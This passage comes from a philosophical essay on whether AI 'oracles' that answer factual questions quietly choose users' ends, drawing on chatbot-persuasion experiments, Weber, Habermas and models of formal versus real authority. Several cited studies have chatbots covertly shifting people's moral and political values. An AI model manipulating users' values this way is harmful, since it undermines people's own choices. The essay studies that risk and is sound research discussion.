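Researchers can better isolate changes in ends by keeping the facts constant. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, designed three chatbots to give the same accurate information about the American defence budget. One framed it to favour lower spending, one to favour higher spending, and one was neutral. Each of the 336 participants talked to one chatbot. Before and after the conversation, they rated how much they wanted to cut or raise the budget on an eight-point scale.

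On average, people moved towards the view their chatbot favoured. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, with some becoming more committed to their original view. The groups were meant to get the same facts, so new facts probably don't explain the difference between them. The framing could still have changed people's beliefs about what the money would achieve, which the study didn't measure. The study also left out 178 of the 514 people recruited, mostly because they didn't finish or had technical problems, and the remaining participants may not be typical.

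In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For half the acts, a chatbot tried, without telling the participants, to raise ratings below 5 and lower those above it. For the other half, a second chatbot discussed something unrelated to morality.

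| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The description of each act stayed the same, so a changed rating seems better evidence of a change in ends than a change in support for a policy is. People found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the persuasion. But the persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate something twice. The neutral conversations don't fully control for this drift, because the acts discussed in them started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation. Even so, how bad people think it is to promote a relative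 depends partly on how much harm they think it does, and a chatbot can change that belief too.

### Conversations without a side to argue

A model can also influence people without being told to. For *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had British participants talk aloud with GPT-4o for roughly ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. When the model had no assigned position, participants' opinions still became more pro-feminist. A control group only recorded their views, so thinking about the subject probably doesn't fully explain the shift. The experiment had 616 participants in total, including two groups whose model was assigned a position.

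Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tried to judge whether this sort of influence is good. They had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six models, while a control group talked about travel. About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The average change on each of 65 proposals tended to match the change in earlier *deliberative polls*, in which random samples of citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss the issues.

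Unlike Armstrong's standard, this one allows people's values to change as long as the changes resemble those produced by careful discussion. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar results don't prove a similar process. Opinions grew closer together in the polls but slightly further apart after the conversations with models. Hewitt and colleagues, too, measured support for policies, so the changes could have been in beliefs, ends or both.

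The experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to measuring ends directly. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. Each participant wrote advice on three dilemmas and completed a values questionnaire after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

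The questionnaire describes people with various priorities, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to each person. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating, so that only the relative importance of the values counted. They then compared personal values, such as achievement and independence, with social ones, such as tradition and care for others.

People who talked to a model shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal values than those who read the summary. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. How much people liked the model didn't predict how far they shifted.

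The conversations took several minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra time to think may explain part of the effect. Each also opened with a set message asking for "the main things worth weighing", which leaves a model far more latitude than a question about survival at five years. We therefore can't conclude from this result that narrow factual answers shift priorities, but it does show why the timing of a test matters. A patient who books treatment straight after a conversation might act on a temporary shift that a test the next day would miss. Waiting a day and answering the question about imaginary treatments again would be an easy precaution.

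### An experiment on factual answers

It is hard to find any experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people asked an AI factual questions and researchers then measured their priorities or trade-offs. Such an experiment could use the patient's decision, with participants randomly assigned to four groups:

| Group | What participants get |
|---|---|
| Control | True answers to factual questions on an unrelated subject |
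| Table | All six survival figures |
| Verdict | "Surgery", in reply to "Which treatment has better survival?" |
| Conversation | True answers to any factual questions they ask about the treatments |

Everyone would spend the same amount of time on the task, then choose a treatment, estimate the survival figures and answer both questions about imaginary treatments. A random half would also give their estimates and weights beforehand, and everyone would give them again two weeks later. To detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, about half the size of those that Rahman and colleagues found, the researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group. If a much smaller experiment found no change, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

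If weights moved by the same amount in the table and conversation groups, the likely cause would be the survival figures, which both groups could learn. If the weights moved only in the conversation group, the cause would have to be something about the conversation, such as which other facts came up or how the oracle worded them. Showing some people a transcript of another participant's conversation would help separate the effect of reading the answers from the effect of asking the questions.

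Some participants in the verdict group might choose surgery because the oracle named it, even though that goes against their own weights. The group might still show no change in weights, so the researchers should also check whether each participant's choice follows from their own estimates and weights.

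## Judging whether the choice of ends was delegated

A patient can let the oracle choose an end without changing their mind, as when they book surgery because of a five-year measure they didn't choose. A test for changes in how the patient weighs their ends would miss this, so we also need a way to judge who chose the end. Political theorists have argued for more than a century about a similar problem with governments and their scientific advisers.

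### Who chooses when experts advise

In 1963 the philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas described three ways science and politics can work together, according to Sager's *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (2007).

In the *decisionist* model, politicians choose the ends and experts work out the means. The safety case for oracles relies on the same division. The model's best-known defender is the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote in the 1904 essay *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* that "an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do". People can use science to learn whether a means will achieve their end, what else it will cause, and what they will lose by it, but they have to weigh those losses themselves.

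Weber gave experts a larger role than this division suggests. They can also check whether a person's ends are consistent and bring out standards the person has never put into words. For example, a patient might prefer radiation based on the figures for one and five years. Using only arithmetic, an oracle could tell them that, if only those dates matter, they must be giving the fifth year less than three-quarters of the weight of the first. The patient might agree, or might decide that they had picked the wrong treatment.

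Weber, in *Science as a Vocation*, also saw how the division could fail. Medicine rests on the assumption that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering, whether or not a particular life is worth living. A doctor may therefore keep alive a dying patient who begs to be allowed to die. Weber also warned lecturers against pretending to let the facts speak for themselves, which he called "the most unfair way of putting over a political position". His remedy was for teachers to restrain themselves, which helps less with an oracle because the way it selects facts may come from old records without anyone having decided on it.

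In the *technocratic* model, experts in effect choose both ends and means. Slides by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK, 2014) show researchers setting the objectives and the means, and politicians only carrying them out. This can happen without anyone openly taking over. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* explains that technocrats treat economic growth, stability and security as "objective necessities" and ask experts how best to achieve them. People then stop debating what kind of growth they want and why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas thought this left citizens with nothing to discuss because questions about how to live had become technical problems.

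The decisionist and technocratic models can lead to the same answer. An oracle that answers "surgery" fits the decisionist model if the patient has said that only the fifth year matters, and the technocratic model if the oracle chose the fifth year itself.

Habermas objected to decisionism as well, because it treats what people value as fixed and beyond argument. In the *pragmatist* model, leaders and experts talk to each other, so that facts can change the ends and the ends determine which facts are worth finding. But Hammersley (2017) defends Weber's view, arguing that it was more sophisticated than people recognise and that they mostly reject it because of misconceptions. That seems fair on this point, since Weber accepted that learning what they would have to sacrifice for an end can lead someone to give it up, and denied only that the facts could make the decision for them.

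Sager's survey of the Swiss cantons about their policies for preventing alcohol problems provides some evidence about which arrangement works best. Overall, the most successful model was one in which administrators dominated but had close ties to scientists. But a canton can run an effective programme that its citizens wouldn't have chosen, so we can't infer from this result who should set the ends.

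### Wanting "a good recovery"

Decisionism works only if the ends exist before the facts arrive. Suppose the patient has chosen surgery and asks the oracle, "Which exercise programme gives me the best chance of a good recovery?" The oracle has these figures, which are invented:

| Of 100 patients, three months after surgery | Can climb stairs without stopping | Free of pain |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding programme | 70 | 50 |
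| Gentle programme | 50 | 80 |

The patient has never had a major operation and hasn't thought about stairs or pain. They want a good recovery but haven't decided what would make it good, so they have no hidden weighting that the oracle could discover by asking the right question.

The American philosopher John Dewey thought this was normal. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) bases a method of advising governments on Dewey's account of inquiry. In that account, people notice a problem, say what would solve it, propose some means, and then look at everything those means would cause. What they find may show that they had the wrong end or had left one out. After acting, they look at the effects again.

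Edenhofer and Kowarsch imagine a government that wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. The cheapest way might involve growing a lot of crops for fuel, which could raise food prices and, if land is cleared for the crops, release greenhouse gases. The government would have reason to add food security to its goals, and perhaps to reconsider the 2°C limit. It had always cared about food, but hadn't realised its climate policy would affect it.

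Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Aurel Kolnai contradicted this in the title of his essay *Deliberation Is of Ends*. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, makes Aristotle's remark look less restrictive by pointing out that his phrase for what is "toward the end" covers both causes and *constituents* of an end. A drug is a means to pain relief because it causes the relief, whereas having a constituent of an end is already having some or all of what one wanted.

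Physiotherapy may cause a good recovery, while being able to climb one's own stairs is part of what makes the recovery good. The oracle can learn from medical records how often physiotherapy works, but not whether this patient counts climbing stairs as part of a good recovery. If the oracle reports that 80 of 100 patients recover well, it must be using somebody's list of what a good recovery includes. The list might come from a hospital that counts every patient who goes home and isn't readmitted.

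The philosopher Henry Richardson uses *specifying* an end to mean making it more definite, as when someone spells out what "a good recovery" involves. The dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* notes that this often helps before acting, but that a person's other ends also matter and may conflict. It therefore asks how people can avoid specifying ends arbitrarily. A patient who lives alone on the third floor has good reason to count climbing stairs as part of a good recovery, while one who plays the cello may care more about a painful shoulder.

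Richardson also discusses a sceptic who thinks that ultimate ends are a philosopher's invention and that people don't bother to deliberate about them. Most patients choosing exercises may well not deliberate about them. But to choose a programme sensibly they still need some view of how much stairs and pain matter, and if they don't form one, they will end up acting on somebody else's.

A defender of oracles can accept all this and reply that people who learn from facts what they want are still making their own choice. For example, a patient might read that the demanding programme leaves half of people in pain, and realise that they dread pain more than being slow. The patient has then specified their own end, using a figure the oracle supplied. Wiggins attributes to Aristotle the view that we wish for something because we think it good, rather than thinking it good because we wish for it.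 If so, a fact that changes a wish can correct a judgment about what is good, much as a fact about radiation can correct a belief about survival.

This reply works when the patient sees the figures for stairs and pain, but it fails if the oracle decides what "good" means and reports only the name of a programme. One can try to tell the two cases apart by asking the patient afterwards what they meant by a good recovery. "Getting up to my flat, because I live alone" suggests that they specified the end themselves, while "Whatever that programme is good for" suggests that they didn't. But people can invent reasons after the event, so a sensible answer is evidence rather than proof.

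### The right to say no

Defenders can also argue that delegation requires an act of authorisation, such as telling a surgeon to do whatever seems best. The patient who asked about survival gave the oracle no such authority and can still ignore its answer, so on this view the oracle has at most influenced the decision.

Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy*, make a similar distinction for governments. Experts who advise a government may influence its decisions, but a government that lets an independent central bank set interest rates has delegated a decision. They also observe that politicians who have no clear idea of the problem and no strong views about what to do may easily go along with what experts propose. The experts can then end up deciding without having been given the power to.

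In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects. The projects look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them, and some would be disastrous, so neither will pick one blindly. The boss has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability through more effort.

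A boss who has learned enough picks their own favourite option, but otherwise approves an informed subordinate's favourite, provided the two have similar enough interests for this to beat doing nothing. If the boss and subordinate independently learn enough with probabilities *E* and *e*, the subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the boss could always have overruled it.

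Now put the patient in the boss's place and the oracle in the subordinate's. The treatment that is best by the patient's own weights is worth 10 to them, the one that the oracle names is worth 6, and having no treatment is worth 0. The oracle may simply use a default measure that doesn't fit this patient. The patient's expected benefit is

10*E* + 6(1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose that learning enough to judge for themselves with probability *E* takes the patient time and effort worth 10*E*². The patient's best choice of *E* is then (10 − 6*e*)/20. The table shows the result for two values of *e*, and for an oracle whose default fits the patient better.

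| The oracle | Value of the treatment it names | How often the patient learns enough to judge | How often the oracle's choice prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer half the time | 6 | 35% | 33% |
| Always knows the answer | 6 | 20% | 80% |
| Always knows the answer | 9 | 5% | 95% |

In all three rows, the patient keeps the right to refuse and chooses sensibly how much to check. But the more the oracle knows, and the better its default fits the patient, the less it is worth checking. The last row also shows that an oracle can have a lot of real authority without doing much harm, since the patient there gives up only one point out of ten by following it.

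Someone can rely on an oracle for a fact without letting it choose their ends. A patient who asks how many of 100 surgical patients are alive at five years, and accepts "34" without checking, has relied on the oracle completely for the figure but still decides how much the fifth year matters. The oracle has real authority over an end only if the question had several acceptable answers, depending on how one weighs different considerations, and the patient would in practice have gone along with whichever one they got. The patient's right to reject an answer protects them only to the extent that they are likely to use it.

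Some people will still want to reserve the word "delegate" for deliberate acts, and that may be the better usage for assigning blame. A patient who was misled about what they were asking hardly deserves blame for the oracle's choice of date. But the safety case depends on who supplied the ends, whether or not we call it delegation when the asker didn't. Weber's essay notes that inaction, like action, can amount to favouring some values over others, and leaving out the date does this in a small way.

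### A scale without a line

The patient's possible questions ranged from "How many are alive at five years?" to "What should I do?", with no obvious gap between them. The first and last still differ, just as noon differs from midnight even though no particular minute separates day from night. The five-year question has one true answer whatever anybody wants, while answering "What should I do?" requires some idea of what is worth having. The lack of a clear boundary therefore does not show, as a critic might conclude, that there is no real difference and every question hands over some of the choice of ends.

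Edenhofer and Kowarsch report that Dewey also saw means and ends as a continuum, because an objective in one situation can be a means in another. For example, being alive in five years may be partly a means to seeing one's children grow up. But we can still distinguish a means, such as a hospital appointment, from the end it is meant to serve, such as a longer life.

A safety case fails if it needs a clear line between questions that delegate a choice of ends and questions that don't, because there isn't one. Suppose an oracle's builders argue that it is safe because people may ask it only narrow questions, and narrow questions never delegate a choice of ends. They need a rule for deciding which questions to allow. With other vague boundaries, people often draw a line well on the safe side. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what load will break a bridge sets the limit far below any load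 that might.

That works for bridges because one can weigh a lorry. An asker can't tell from the wording how much a question leaves open, as the missing "at five years" showed. Two questions can look equally safe when only one is, so even a strict rule about wording doesn't give the builders a reliable margin.

A safety case for the oracle could rest on the weaker claim that narrow questions rarely delegate a choice of ends. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that 2% of the questions people believe to be purely factual actually leave such a choice to the oracle. If the questions are independent, the chance that a conversation of twenty includes at least one of these is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Among a million questions there would be about 20,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people are deciding and on whether the oracle makes all these choices in the same direction. This safety case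 doesn't require a sharp line between questions that delegate ends and questions that don't, but it does require evidence for the rate.

### Doctors, books and search engines

Books, doctors and search engines already do everything described so far. A textbook that prints five-year survival rates but not one-year rates sets the time frame over which its readers judge survival. A doctor who just says "surgery" also sets that time frame for the patient. If this counts as delegating ends, people have been doing it for as long as they have taken advice, and it would be unfair to hold an oracle to a standard that no doctor meets.

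*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, October 2026) considers a similar objection about scientific knowledge. It begins with an imaginary oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. Heidari and Mohseni agree that scientists have always depended on one another. But when scientists rely on a human expert, somebody understands the claim, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If no human understands the oracle's answer, there is nobody to question or hold to account.

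The objection is therefore stronger for the patient's survival figures, which any doctor could look up, than for an answer based on ten million records. But even human experts are hard to check. Christensen and colleagues point out that most people can't directly assess a virologist's reasoning and have to go by signs such as a post at a respected institute. Judging the advice gets harder when an equally qualified expert recommends the opposite, as often happened during the coronavirus pandemic.

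Disagreement among advisers helps people who want to keep choosing their own ends. Suppose 60% of doctors answer "Which treatment has better survival?" from five-year figures and 40% from one-year figures, and the two sets of figures favor different treatments. A patient who asks two doctors at random will get different answers 48% of the time, and can then find out that the question has two answers. A patient who asks one oracle twice will probably get the same answer both times and feel reassured.

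A single oracle can do better or worse than a doctor picked at random. Suppose also that 60% of patients would be better off with surgery by their own weights. A doctor picked at random names the wrong treatment for 48% of patients. An oracle that always uses the five-year figures is wrong for 40%, and one that always uses the one-year figures is wrong for 60%. Among 10,000 patients, the choice of default determines whether 4,000 or 6,000 are told the wrong treatment.

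Readers of a book can also see its column headings, and a reviewer can complain that one is missing. A search engine often lists pages by several authors, who may have used different dates. A one-word answer in a private conversation comes with no headings and no other authors' answers to compare it with. Weber thought lecturers should keep their politics out of the classroom partly because students had to sit in silence. He wanted prophets and demagogues to speak in the street, "where criticism is possible".

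The oracle also has an advantage, because researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times with small changes, find its default and get it changed for everyone, which they can't do with the habits of ten thousand surgeons. But somebody has to run the tests, and the company that operates the oracle has to act on the results.

Heidari and Mohseni propose that people may hand a research task to an AI only if the scientific community can still understand and contest the results, and accountable humans still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. Nobody can see whether a researcher who takes up an AI's top-ranked question really chose it, so they ask that a named person be responsible for the choice, give reasons for it and have "real authority to reject an AI's proposals". They also worry that research will narrow if everyone asks the same system what to study, though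 they acknowledge that better systems might deliberately vary their suggestions.

They apply this even to an AI that knows human values perfectly. They argue that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from people deliberating and voting. The comparison fits public decisions better than a patient's, since a patient needn't persuade anyone else, but correctly predicting that a patient would choose radiation still isn't the same as the patient choosing it.

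The test may miss the patient's case. The patient chose the question and could have decided what the answer meant for them, but the oracle set the date between those two steps, when it turned "better survival" into a number. Heidari and Mohseni recognise that choices of method can contain value judgments, such as how much evidence is enough when mistakes are serious. They give such choices to researchers and stakeholders, sometimes jointly, but a patient alone with an oracle has no researcher to make them.

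### Reporting results for several ends

Edenhofer and Kowarsch suggest that experts should act as mapmakers. They would take several rival goals, work out the means to each and their side effects, and state their assumptions. Politicians would then choose the route after a public debate. The experts would have to agree only about the consequences of each policy, not about which policy was best. Politicians would also find it harder to claim that science had left no alternative.

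They say that one of the working groups of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, did some of this in 2014. It explored what more and less ambitious limits on warming would involve, without recommending one. Edenhofer co-chaired that group, so this is an assessment of work he helped lead.

The patient can ask for the same thing: "For each result I might care about, how does each treatment do?" The map has to show how every treatment does on every result, because a list of only the top treatment for each result can leave out the best one. The invented smaller operation probably suits most patients best, but it would not be on that list, since radiation does better at one year and surgery does better at five.

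Someone also has to choose which results go on the map. Here are the survival figures for surgery and radiation with three more years filled in, on the assumption that deaths fall evenly between the first and fifth years:

| Alive out of 100 | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After the treatment period | 90 | 100 |
| At one year | 68 | 77 |
| At two years | 59.5 | 63.3 |
| At three years | 51 | 49.5 |
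| At four years | 42.5 | 35.8 |
| At five years | 34 | 22 |

If an oracle reports results for the treatment period and years one, two and five, radiation is ahead in three of the four rows. If it instead reports years one, three, four and five, surgery is ahead in three of the four. Both reports are accurate, but a patient who just counts the rows will choose radiation after reading the first and surgery after reading the second.

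Edenhofer and Kowarsch are aware of this danger and quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They propose involving politicians and other affected people in choosing what to map, and making sure the map covers the values people disagree about.

For dates, the patient can ask for every year, so the oracle has none to choose. No such complete list exists for outcomes such as pain, breathlessness, time in hospital or being a burden to one's family. The patient can name the outcomes they care about before seeing any figures, and add to the list when an answer brings up something new. They will still miss whatever they haven't thought of. People who had the same operation two years ago might suggest outcomes that neither the patient nor the oracle would have listed.

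A longer list is also harder to use. Ten results make 45 pairs that a patient might have to trade off against each other. A patient who asks the oracle to cut the list down to the important results has delegated a choice of ends. A patient who reads the whole list and then asks "So which one?" has also delegated a choice of ends, but has at least seen what they are leaving to the oracle.
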